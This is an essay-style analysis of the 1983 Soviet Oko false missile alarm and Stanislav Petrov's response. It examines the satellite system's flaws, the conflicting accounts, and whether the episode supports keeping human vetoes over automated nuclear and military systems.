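# The 1983 Soviet False Missile Alarm as Evidence for Human Vetoes under Time Pressure

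## What is the claim that the 1983 alarm supports human vetoes?

On 26 September 1983 Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched American missile fields, reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow that handled the satellites' data. He correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Writers on nuclear weapons and military automation have since used the episode as their standard example to argue that a person with only a few minutes to think can stop a machine's fatal mistake, and that armed forces should therefore keep a person in a position to do so.

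Elsa Kania, in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018), praises Petrov for a remarkable call under enormous stress. She supposes that an officer who trusted the early-warning system (the satellites, radars and command centres that detect missile launches and report them) might have brought on a thermonuclear war. She draws from the episode a general lesson about the importance of human decisions in what she calls the machine age of warfare. The 2018 text is a reprint, and the Center for a New American Security (2017), the Washington think tank where she was an adjunct fellow, posted its opening on 16 November 2017.

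*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the 1983 alarm as a historical warning against automated retaliation. According to the overview, Soviet protocol treated such a signal as a real attack, a counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on, and an artificial intelligence (AI) in control could have started a nuclear war. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who ask for a "human in the loop" have Petrov in mind. He traces the joint American and Chinese statement of 2024, which denied AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, to the same belief in human control, though he doubts that a human presence gives much protection. Vladimir Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club on 1 October 2026 that any algorithm would have taken the 1983 signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike, according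 to Vzglyad's *Путин рассказал, как советский ракетчик предотвратил начало ядерной войны в 1983 году* (2026).

### The decision window

Time pressure makes the claim important. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a nuclear warhead out of the atmosphere and releases it to fall on another continent. The flight between the United States and the Soviet Union took about half an hour. Nobody can recall an ICBM after launch, so a government that fires because of a false report cannot undo the mistake. But if the report is true and the government waits too long, it may lose its missiles before it can fire them.

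Satellites detect a launch before radars do. A rocket's engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, and an infrared sensor in orbit can detect the heat of the exhaust soon after the rocket clears the clouds. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile over North America from a radar on Soviet soil until the missile has climbed above the horizon, well into its flight. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the satellite system promised the Soviets "a few much-needed minutes" in which to decide. But until the radars can look for the same missiles, officers have to judge the satellites' report without independent confirmation from sensors that work on a different principle.

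The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a decision can still matter, and it is much shorter than the missiles' flight. The satellites have to follow a hot spot for long enough that a computer can classify it as a missile. The duty officer has to read the screens, ask about the equipment and form a view. The officers in the command centre above him then have to form their own, and so on upward. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, counts at least three such layers above the centre that operated the satellites. Someone must then reach the political leaders, who may be asleep, and brief them. Finally, an order has to reach the missile crews in time for their missiles to get away before the warheads land. Some of these steps can overlap, since a computer may alert several levels at once, but they all have to fit within the half-hour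 flight.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, puts the five missiles reported in Petrov's alarm 20 minutes from Soviet territory, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language report on his article in the journal *Survival*. If that figure is right, an officer who took five minutes to decide would have left fifteen for everything else. Orlando points out that the warning time is less than half an hour for neighbours such as India and Pakistan, and for any country with missile submarines off its coast. He thinks hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could cut it to three minutes.

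### Three postures for retaliation

How long a government has to decide depends on what it intends to wait for before firing. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor reports alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It saves land-based missiles from destruction in their silos, but the decision depends entirely on the sensors and the people who read them. Launch from under attack means firing after the first enemy warheads have exploded but while the attack is still going on. Even a well-coordinated strike cannot hit every target at once, so some missiles can be launched after others have been destroyed. Retaliation after riding out an attack means absorbing the whole attack and then firing the weapons that survive. It gives leaders the most time, provided that enough weapons, commanders and communication lines survive.

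If the plan is launch on warning, a false alarm that convinces every level of command can end in a real launch, because the plan does not require anyone to have seen an explosion. Launch from under attack and retaliation after riding out an attack do require explosions. Under those plans, a false alarm could still put forces on higher readiness, frighten people and make the next mistake more likely, but a launch would need some further error. For this reason Podvig calls launch on warning an assumption that is absolutely critical to the story in which Petrov saved the world, and he thinks the assumption is wrong for the Soviet Union of 1983.

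Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, partly because both arsenals were near "hair-trigger alert", ready for rapid launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, agrees that thousands of Soviet warheads stood ready for use at short notice. But a missile that can launch within minutes may still be part of a plan that waits for the first explosion. High alert makes a hasty launch possible, but judging whether it was probable also requires knowing the plan.

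The American record is ambiguous. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified government documents, describes a US policy of not relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" while leaving Soviet planners unsure how Washington would respond. Richard Garwin, a science adviser, thought that the option to launch on warning strengthened deterrence, but Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*.

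Writers also use these terms differently. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, applies "launch-under-attack" to postures that let a president retaliate before anyone has confirmed a detonation, which is launch on warning in the sense above. Soviet planners used their own distinctions. In a note for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig reports that Gennady Khromov, commenting on a book about Russian strategic forces, objected that its terms owed too much to the American debate. The Russian terms distinguish a strike that comes before the impact (*vstrechnyy*) from one that comes after it (*otvetnyy*), and Podvig translates the compound *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as launch under attack. Two writers can therefore agree that the Soviet Union was preparing to "launch under attack" but disagree completely about whether a false alarm could have set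 off a war.

### Approving, stopping and reporting

A human veto is a person's power to stop an automated system's action or reject its conclusion before it takes effect. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", is vaguer. Kania complained in her commentary that the US military still had no full, formal definition of it five years after a Pentagon directive demanded appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The phrase can cover people in three quite different positions.

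A person can have one of three roles in a decision to fire a weapon. The roles may look the same to an observer, but under time pressure the difference between them is very large. Some people must approve the action before it happens, so the weapon isn't fired if they hesitate, faint or run out of time. Others can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead, and if they are still undecided when the window closes, the weapon fires. A third group only reports what a machine has found. Somebody else then decides, and the reporter's influence depends on whether that person listens, has other information, and would have acted on the machine's finding anyway.

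Accounts of Petrov's decision disagree about his role without acknowledging it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which calls the case an "oft-cited example", says he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command, and Keating tells it the same way. In that version, "veto" is a fair word, because Petrov blocked a message and the leaders never had to consider it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says he reported a malfunction to his superiors, which makes him an adviser giving his opinion of the data. In Korducki's article, Podvig places him several layers down, in a post that monitored data, where he could neither approve a retaliatory launch nor stop one. If Podvig is right, Petrov's decision was a report rather than a veto.

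### The argument in six links

Most of the people who invoke Petrov do so in a sentence or two and leave the reasoning to the reader. Written out, it has six links:

1. Petrov held a veto over what the machine had set in motion.
2. His judgement that the alarm was false came from skill and not from luck.
3. Without that judgement a Soviet launch would probably have followed.
4. Other officers in his place would usually have done as well.
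5. A machine in his place would have done worse.
6. The lesson carries over to other automated weapons.

Each of the six links can fail while the other five hold, so the sections below test them separately. Someone who gives each link four chances in five, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only about one chance in four. The links are not independent, so the figure is only a caution against trusting a story because every step sounds likely. A broken link would not show that human vetoes are a bad idea, since there may be other grounds for them, but it would limit what this one night can prove. For example, if the case did not involve a veto, it might still be evidence for letting a person comment on a machine's findings.

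Writers disagree most sharply about whether the Soviets would have launched if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. Orlando holds that Petrov's superiors, given the tension of that year, would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Podvig says that nobody would have launched anything on that information. Petrov's good sense does not settle this dispute about Soviet procedure, because he could have judged the alarm correctly even if his report made little difference to the outcome.

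The links about skill and about other officers are in tension, which makes the popular argument weaker than its users seem to notice. Kania describes the decision at the start of her essay as "a guess and gut instinct". A few paragraphs later she grounds it in Petrov's understanding that a real American strike would involve a massive salvo and not a handful of missiles. This makes the outcome look more like competence than luck, but she then adds that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. Petrov agreed with her. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he told the BBC, in a remark that Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* repeats. But a rule requiring a human decision-maker has to work with whoever is on shift, so the more exceptional Petrov was, the less a defence ministry can learn from his case about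 the next officer. Kania takes this problem seriously. She writes that "merely having a human notionally 'in the loop' is not enough", because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Her essay supports training people to doubt their systems more than it supports simply having a person present.

The Soviet computer wrongly classified the signal as an attack in 1983. We can only infer what a different machine would have done with other data or instructions. A comparison of humans and machines also has to count the opposite error, missing a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* sets out the case that an automated system can retaliate after a first strike has crippled a country's command network, and can make early warning less likely to miss a real attack. A person who can reject a false warning can also reject a true one, though no real attack has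 ever tested this.

The last step in the argument generalizes from Petrov's case to the rest of warfare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a design requirement from the case, asking whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit the kind of disobedience Petrov showed. This assumes that operators have time to disobey. Kania herself discusses Petrov alongside the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Patriot air-defence batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003. In both of those incidents, people were formally in charge but trusted the system too much. She also concedes that attacks with many missiles at once had already pushed air defence towards automation because people could not react fast enough. Petrov had minutes to decide and superiors who could check his answer,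 so his case may not be a useful guide for an operator who has seconds and nobody to ask.

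## What happened at Serpukhov-15 on 26 September 1983?

The alarm came from Oko ("eye"), a satellite system that the Soviet military had formally accepted into full service only nine months earlier, in December 1982. Seven of its satellites were working on the night of 26 September 1983. Computers on the ground turned the satellites' signals into warnings without waiting for human approval. They reported five missiles that did not exist, partly because of where the satellites were pointed.

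### Where Oko looked

American early-warning satellites could detect hot exhaust against the ground, but the Soviet Oko satellites could detect a burning rocket only against the black background of space. Each Oko satellite had to look almost sideways, past the edge of the planet, and wait for a rocket to climb into view. Geoffrey Forden, a missile-warning specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a missile became visible at a height of five or ten miles. He points out that the sideways view also reduced glare, because sunlight reflected from cloud or snow near the edge of the Earth passes through a long stretch of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbs much of it. Ordinary glare should therefore have been too faint to look like an engine.

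Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives several reasons for this design besides a shortage of good sensors. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator. One that looked down on the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union either could not or would not build relay stations in allied countries. Early Soviet warning satellites also lasted only about two years, and it cost more to put such short-lived satellites into geostationary orbit.

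The engineers chose a long elliptical orbit instead, about 600 kilometres above the Earth at its lowest point and about 39,700 kilometres at its highest. Each orbit takes roughly 718 minutes, so a satellite circles the Earth twice for each turn of the planet and passes over the same places every day. On Podvig's figures, an Oko satellite moved at about 10 kilometres a second at the lowest point and about 1.5 at the highest, so it spent most of its time high over the northern hemisphere. For about six hours a day it was positioned to watch the American missile fields. During those hours, seen from a Minuteman, the standard American ICBM, at the end of its powered flight, the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon. From the satellite, the missile's exhaust therefore appeared against dark sky.

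Each satellite could observe the missile fields for six hours a day, so four were just enough to cover them around the clock. The full design had nine, so that several would see the same fields at once. Podvig explains that this overlap was a precaution against the sun. Direct sunlight, or sunlight reflected off cloud, might blind one satellite but was unlikely to blind all those in view of the fields. In September 1983 there were seven satellites, which together provided 42 hours of coverage a day, so for part of each day only one could see the missile fields.

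Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and a solid-state infrared sensor. Several smaller telescopes probably gave a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. The satellite sent its pictures in real time to Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Computers there assessed the signal automatically, and operators could also check it against the wide-angle picture.

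The Oko satellites had a poor record. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites self-destructed this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. Podvig's list of launches shows that Cosmos 1481 failed to reach its working orbit in July 1983 and that Cosmos 1456 self-destructed in August, less than four months after launch. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) also notes that the Soviet Union had put Oko into service before it was fully ready.

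### How sunlight could look like a launch

The fullest physical explanation comes from Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. They reconstruct that Cosmos 1382, launched in June 1982, was on watch that night and was just reaching the highest point of its orbit. Northern Europe below it was dark, while in the United States it was Sunday afternoon. By their account, the sun was directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, as seen from the satellite.

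Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one sensor. Near the autumn equinox, when the sun is almost directly over the equator, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected many times more light towards the satellite, like mirrors. The clouds also had to be high, above much of the air that would otherwise have weakened the light, so the satellite's sideways view gave little of its normal protection. The infrared sensor then received a bright signal that resembled the glow of hot exhaust gas. As different clouds began to reflect sunlight this way, the computer counted one launch and then others.

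Forden and his co-authors present this as a guess. They cite no weather record for Montana, and they write about the clouds over Malmstrom conditionally. As supporting evidence, they note that in 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, where it watched the same missile fields from a second angle. If glare misled one satellite, the other would have a clear view.

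Podvig's 2002 history weakens that inference a little, because the idea for such a satellite predated the alarm. It dates the arrival of the first one, Cosmos 1546, to May 1984, but shows that the Soviet Union had registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982. Soviet engineers had also tried a warning satellite in geostationary orbit in 1975. The alarm may still have sped up the new satellite or given it a new purpose.

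The official finding, as far as anyone outside Russia knows, fits the sunlight explanation. The military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. According to Podvig's 2025 paper, the commission reportedly found that the system's software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting conditions. On that account, the sensor registered real light, which the program then misclassified as a burning engine.

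Newspaper interviews with Petrov add details that are harder to fit into this account. South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* gives the sunlight explanation as the inquiry's conclusion, but also mentions a malfunction that investigators found in one of the satellites weeks later. A Knight Ridder interview with Petrov, printed in the American newspaper Sun Journal in December 2004, reports that the panel found numerous other faults in Oko, that computer assembly workers in Moldova were blamed, and that assembly then moved to Ukraine. Fixing a badly assembled computer would not fix a badly written classification rule, though the commission may have found both faults. Without its report, nobody can tell whether the assembly faults contributed to this alarm or were found only because investigators were examining the system.

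The sun had interfered with Soviet warning systems before. *C3I False Alarms* lists an incident from 25 December 1982, when radio noise from the sun set off warnings at the radar stations near Sevastopol and Balkhash. Because radars work on a different principle, the episode would not have taught anyone how a cloud could affect an infrared telescope.

### The night in order

Petrov was a military software engineer. According to Russia Matters, he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting Oko's programs, but he also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the command centre to stay familiar with the system. The Sun Journal reports that he had also written the emergency protocol. On the night of the alarm he sat on a mezzanine above the main hall. His staff worked at terminals below him, and a two-storey map on the far wall outlined the United States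 and the Soviet Union in green lights. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red panel flashed the word "Start". The computer had registered one missile launch from the United States, and a light on the map marked the place. Petrov told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he and his crew were in a state of shock for 15 seconds, according to a note that *Peace Magazine* printed with the article by Forden and colleagues. People in the hall stood up and looked towards the mezzanine, and Petrov shouted at them to sit down and get back to work.

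The computers ran a series of verifications, all of which confirmed the launch. The crew also checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Such checks can reveal a broken component or a corrupted message, but they are much less useful when the program misreads sunlight, because it will misread the same light in the same way each time the crew repeats the test.

Within a few minutes the computer had reported more launches, usually given as five in all. The Soviet system issued a more serious alarm for a group of missiles than for a single one, so after several reported launches the display changed from a launch report to "missile attack".

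The warning seems to have gone up the chain of command without Petrov's input. In his 2025 paper, Podvig describes the alarm going automatically from Serpukhov-15 to the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up. It then appears to have gone through the whole chain to the Central Command Post of the General Staff, the headquarters of the Soviet armed forces. Petrov also told Hoffman that an alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically. Forden and his colleagues are more cautious. They think automatic transmission is possible, because Petrov later said that people higher up the chain were calling him to ask for information.

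The operators looked for a rocket plume in the wide-angle picture and did not find one. This was a useful check, but the picture came from the same space-based system as the alarm, so it was not independent confirmation. Ground radar could have provided that, but not in time. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, mentions that the ground radars had failed to corroborate the launches even minutes later, implying that this helped Petrov decide. That is doubtful because, by the figures of Forden and his colleagues, a radar would have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars would have detected nothing by then whether or not the missiles existed.

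Petrov had a telephone to his superiors in one hand and an intercom to his staff in the other. He told the command centre of the early-warning army that the alarm was false. Five missiles seemed to him too few for an American first strike, and he did not fully trust the new system. The Sun Journal describes his voice as firm, but he told its interviewer that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" certain.

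He then waited for what he remembered as about 15 terrifying minutes. Counting the few minutes he had spent deciding, the wait ended a little under 20 minutes after the first siren. By then radars should have been able to detect real warheads, and by the shortest flight-time estimates the first would have been about to land. Nothing appeared, and his colleagues congratulated him.

### Did he tell anyone?

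In many popular accounts, Petrov kept the alarm to himself. RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command and that he didn't. According to a newspaper article held by the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify his superiors of a report he thought was false. Forden wrote that Petrov refused to pass the alert on, and Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol wrote in a joint article that Petrov "took no action". History News Network's account differs in that Petrov told the duty officer the alarm was false, which stopped the message from going up the chain.

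Petrov contradicted the claim that he took no action. "I reported the attack was false," he told the South China Morning Post, and he described the telephone in his hand. The Sun Journal interview also includes the call, as does Podvig's 2025 paper, which draws on Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Hoffman's recorded interview with Petrov from January 2006. Podvig and two co-authors had earlier written that Petrov took no action, so his 2025 paper corrects that article on this point.

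The mistake could easily arise from shortening "Petrov did not report an attack" to "Petrov did not report." Forden quotes Petrov as evidence that he refused to report, but in the quotation Petrov explains that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. That is a reason for calling an alarm false and has no bearing on whether he picked up the telephone.

The History News Network version has a different problem, because if the first alarm went up the chain automatically, Petrov held no veto over it. He could only send a second message telling the people who had received the alarm that it was wrong. Podvig believes this is what happened, and that Petrov's assessment followed the alarm through the same levels of command. His evidence is weaker for the levels above the army command centre, so he writes only that the alarm "appears" to have gone all the way.

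### Where the evidence comes from

No government has released a document about the alarm. Podvig calls the documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent". Our knowledge of the alarm comes from one participant's interviews, one general's memoir, and a few Russian histories by writers with access to veterans of the early-warning system.

Petrov is the main witness. Hoffman interviewed him for the *Washington Post* in 1999 and returned to the story in *The Dead Hand*, and most later accounts draw on those two texts. Podvig's footnotes for the sequence of alarms, Petrov's call and his reasons for making it lead back to Hoffman, whose source was Petrov. Two writers who agree about the night may therefore both be relying on Petrov's memory. He was also speaking at least 15 years after the event, to people who wanted to hear about a narrow escape.

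General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence forces, is the other important source. He published his memoir in a Russian military history journal in 1993, before Petrov's name was widely known. The commission's reported finding about the software comes from him. Votintsev was not neutral, since the system belonged to his own forces, but Podvig's 2002 history cites the memoir for Oko's spacecraft malfunctions and software problems and for serious data-processing problems at the radar stations. A commander trying to protect his reputation would probably have left these out. The memoir is also useful because Votintsev was above Petrov in the chain of command and saw the inquiry from the command's side.

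Podvig draws on two semi-official Russian histories from 2003 for background. He cites N. G. Zavaliy's book for the claim that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and Mikhail Pervov's for other false alarms of the period. Such histories contain much that nobody else recorded, but they seldom cite the documents behind their claims, so readers usually cannot check them.

In 2002 Podvig wrote that the system "almost generated a serious false alarm" in 1983. But by 2025, with Hoffman's later interview and book available, he described an alarm that had been generated, transmitted and, it appears, received by the General Staff.

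The accounts also disagree about a number of details:

| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Missiles reported | Five in most accounts; one followed by five more in The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* |
| Time Petrov took to decide | Three minutes (South China Morning Post); under five minutes (Hoffman's 1999 interview) |
| Time available | Nine minutes for Petrov to assess the threat (South China Morning Post); about 12 for the Kremlin to wake up and decide (Sun Journal) |
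| Computer checks | More than 30 (South China Morning Post); a check of equipment and software, with no number (Podvig) |
| Staff on duty | 240 (South China Morning Post); 120 (Sun Journal) |
| Working satellites | Nine (Forden and colleagues); seven (Podvig) |

Some of these differences matter little. The two figures for the time available could both be right, because one is for the officer and the other is for the leaders. The full design had nine satellites, but Podvig's list of launches, with its estimates of when each satellite stopped working, settles the number working that night at seven.

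How long Petrov took to decide is harder to establish. The Christian Science Monitor, which also interviewed him, reports that the later launches appeared within five minutes of the first. If he reached his judgement in less than five minutes, he must have done so while launches were still appearing on the screen or immediately after the last of them. He may have doubted the first alarm from the start and held to that view as the number rose, or he may have spoken to his superiors more than once. The published accounts describe a single decision at a single moment, but years of retelling could easily have simplified several minutes of confused conversation.

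The figure of more than 30 checks should carry the least weight. Of these accounts, only the newspaper's gives a number, and it is unclear what the newspaper was counting. Thirty automatic tests by one computer on one satellite's data would be much weaker evidence of an attack than 30 independent checks.

Petrov's two interviews from 2004 differ on whether he was sweating. He was drenched in sweat in one and "not sweating" in the other, though his legs were weak. The staff numbers also differ by a factor of two, although the two reporters spoke to him at most about a year apart. His interviews agree on the main events. He saw a small number of missiles, telephoned his superiors to call the alarm false, and later got into trouble over his paperwork. It seems reasonable to trust him on those points and to treat anything measured in minutes as approximate.

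The date, 26 September, matters more than the other details because Forden and his co-authors' explanation, in which clouds acted as mirrors, requires the sun to be near the equinox. *C3I False Alarms* gives the same date and cause. If a Soviet document placed the alarm in a different season, the sunlight explanation would need new calculations, although the commission's reported finding about difficult lighting could still be correct.

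### What happened to Petrov afterwards

The commission's officers questioned Petrov for many hours. By his account, Votintsev had at first praised him and promised him a reward, but the reward never came. His superiors instead disciplined him for not filling in the duty log during the alarm. Petrov explained that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

Petrov believed that the log was a pretext. Forden and his colleagues report that he thought the investigators tried to make him the scapegoat so that they could blame human error and avoid admitting that the Soviet Union had rushed a flawed system into service. He told the South China Morning Post, more mildly, that his superiors would have had to admit the technology was faulty to reward him, and nobody wanted to do that. No document confirms his interpretation of their motives, but it fits the commission's reported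 finding that the software was at fault, which left little to blame Petrov for except his paperwork.

According to some Western accounts, Petrov was driven out of the army, but he denied this. He told the Sun Journal that his superiors had not persecuted him and that he had kept working command shifts in the bunker, although he received no further promotion. He left the military in 1984 and joined a technical organisation that worked on satellites. He retired in 1993 to look after his wife. After she died of a brain tumour, he borrowed money to pay for her funeral and worked as a security guard on a building site to repay the loan.

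The Soviet Union kept the alarm secret, and Petrov's part in it became public only in the 1990s, when Russian journalists found him after Votintsev's memoir appeared. He was living in a small flat in Fryazino, outside Moscow, on a military pension that the South China Morning Post put at about 180 dollars a month. He was recognised more abroad than in his own country. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote about the Dresden Prize he received for preventing a nuclear war.

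Petrov died at home on 19 May 2017, aged 77. His death went unnoticed until September, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). He received the Future of Life Award posthumously the following year, according to a short biography on the EA Forum. He had told the South China Morning Post that he was just doing his job.

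## Why did Petrov judge the alarm false, and was it skill?

Petrov explained his decision to reporters several times between 1999 and 2013, and the explanations do not quite match. Podvig, drawing on Hoffman's interviews with him, reports that Petrov thought a surprise American attack unlikely, expected a real attack to involve more missiles, and considered the satellite system so new that its reliability was still in question. His operators had also searched the wide-angle picture and found no launch. An instructor could have taught officers to weigh all of this before the shift began. But Petrov also spoke of a feeling and a guess, so anyone who calls his judgement skilled has to explain what led him to it.

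### Five missiles

Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles, which he explained in a *Washington Post* interview, *I Had A Funny Feeling in My Gut* (Hoffman, 1999). He had heard many times that an American nuclear attack would be massive, to overwhelm Soviet defences in a single stroke. His screens showed five missiles, and he thought five could do little damage.

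Petrov's reasoning that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles was sound but incomplete. A government that strikes first with nuclear weapons has to destroy the other side's ability to strike back, or it risks its own destruction. Five missiles would have left nearly the whole Soviet arsenal intact and given Soviet leaders strong reason to use it.

But the argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles only rules out a deliberate first strike, and Petrov told his superiors that there were no missiles at all. Five real missiles could have been launched by accident or without authorisation. The argument is therefore a good reason for leaders not to retaliate, but a weaker reason to believe that no missiles were coming.

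The count might also have been incomplete. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the siren went off for the second missile about a minute after the first, and the others followed. Even a large salvo has a first missile, so a single launch on the screen was little evidence of what was coming. The small number became informative only as the minutes passed and the total stayed at five.

### A surprise attack in a tense autumn

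Petrov told the Sun Journal that political relations with the United States could not have been worse, but that anyone who launched such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". He may have meant that no sane government would start a nuclear war, or only that none would start one with five missiles. Podvig takes the broader view that Soviet officers generally expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and that this expectation let them dismiss warnings that came without either.

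Soviet leaders were less confident than Petrov. Hoffman cites a claim by Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was obsessed with the possibility of a surprise nuclear attack and had told Soviet spies abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing one. The National Security Archive (2018) lists later documents that also suggest the leadership feared an attack. In November 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, acknowledged in *Pravda* that the Soviets could not tell a NATO exercise from a real attack. In September 1984 the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, was still describing the detection of a nuclear strike as his agency's most important task. Both documents were written after the alarm, so they show the mood of the leadership and not anything Petrov had read.

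If the KGB could not rule out a surprise attack, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in no position to do so by judging American intentions. He could have argued better from the base rate, meaning how often attacks occur, regardless of any particular alarm. No attack had come in the thousands of nights since both countries acquired ICBMs. A tense year raises the base rate, but from a very low level.

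### A new system with known faults

Petrov had worked on the satellite system since its beginnings in the 1970s, and he told Hoffman that it was "raw". He tuned its programs, so he had better grounds for this opinion than most of his superiors. Podvig adds that operators of Soviet warning systems widely regarded them as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly.

No one has published a count of Soviet false alarms, but American figures give an idea of scale. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, takes them from a report to the US Senate. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 routine conference calls a year about possible missiles. Officers judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be potentially threatening to North America. The North American Aerospace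 Defense Command estimated that faulty computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Officers who did this kind of work learned early that most alarms did not signal an attack.

Petrov's distrust of the system is hard to reconcile with his argument about the number of missiles, though. If Oko was too unproven for him to believe its warning, he also could not be sure that there were only five missiles. A faulty system might have detected five out of five hundred. Relying on its count while rejecting its warning is defensible only if he thought it was more likely to report a few false missiles than to miss hundreds of real ones.

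### The empty picture and the thirty checks

Petrov's only evidence that night from outside the classification program came from the operators who searched the wide-angle picture. The BBC describes "satellite radar operators" who told him they had registered no missiles, and these were probably the same people, mislabeled. The operators were only a support service, and the protocol required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer's readings, so Petrov gave weight to evidence he was supposed to treat as secondary.

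The operators' failure to find a missile plume was evidence against an attack, but its strength depends on how reliably they would have seen a real one. If they would have spotted a plume three times in four, finding none should have cut the odds of an attack to a quarter of what they had been. If they would have spotted one only half the time, it should have halved the odds. According to Forden and his co-authors, the sun was directly behind the missile field from the satellite's position, so glare could have hidden a real plume in the image the operators checked.

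Petrov also told Hoffman he was influenced by the lack of any detection from the ground radars. It should not have influenced him, because those radars could not yet have detected a real missile.

The computer, however, rated the reliability of its alert as "highest". The South China Morning Post mentioned 30-odd computer checks. These were probably the 28 or 29 "security levels" that Petrov later described to the BBC, which a target had to pass before the system announced a launch.

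The thirty confirmations all came from checks on light that one satellite had collected, so a single error could affect them all. If the checks had failed independently, and each had wrongly passed a false signal half the time, all thirty would have passed the same false signal about once in a billion tries. Hoffman writes that the computer weighed the signal against static, a test that protects against random noise in the electronics. But sunlight from a cloud is a strong, real signal, and a program that mistakes it for a rocket at the first check is likely to make the same mistake at the others. Thirty confirmations would then be little stronger evidence than one.

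A second satellite viewing from a different angle, or a radar, could have provided more evidence. RAND, the American research organisation, describes the weakness of relying on one satellite in a hypothetical scenario where only one Russian satellite can see the northern United States. It detects flares but cannot immediately distinguish missile launches from fires at oil and gas facilities or from sunlight on high cloud.

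Petrov told the BBC that the strength and clarity of the alert had made him suspicious, because he was not sure that a target could pass every level of checks under those circumstances. This reasoning works only if real launches tend to produce more doubtful readings than false alarms do. An engineer who had spent years adjusting the programs might well have known that. But he made the remark thirty years after the event, and it does not appear in the 1999 interview.

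### What the number of missiles was worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine reasons of this kind. It multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the chance of seeing the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The figures in the following example are invented, since nobody knows the true ones, and serve only to compare the strength of Petrov's reasons.

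Suppose the chance of an American attack on that particular night was 1 in 10,000, and a real attack would certainly have set off the alarm. Suppose also that Oko produced one false multi-missile alarm a year, or a 1 in 365 chance on any given night. Dividing 1/10,000 by 1/365 gives odds of about 0.037 to 1 that an alarm means a real attack, so about one such alarm in 28 would be genuine. Because attacks were so rare and the system so unreliable, a false alarm was much more likely than an attack even before Petrov considered the number of missiles.

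The number of missiles on the screen also affects the estimate. Suppose a real attack would show only a handful 1% of the time, because nearly all real attacks would be massive, and a false alarm would show a handful 90% of the time. A handful is then 90 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 2,500. If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles and the percentages were reversed, the ratio would have been 90 to 1 in favour of an attack.

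| What the screen shows | Chance of this in a real attack | Chance of this in a false alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm, number ignored | 100% | 1 in 365 per night | about 1 in 28 |
| A handful of missiles | 1% | 90% | about 1 in 2,500 |
| Hundreds of missiles | 90% | 1% | about 77% |

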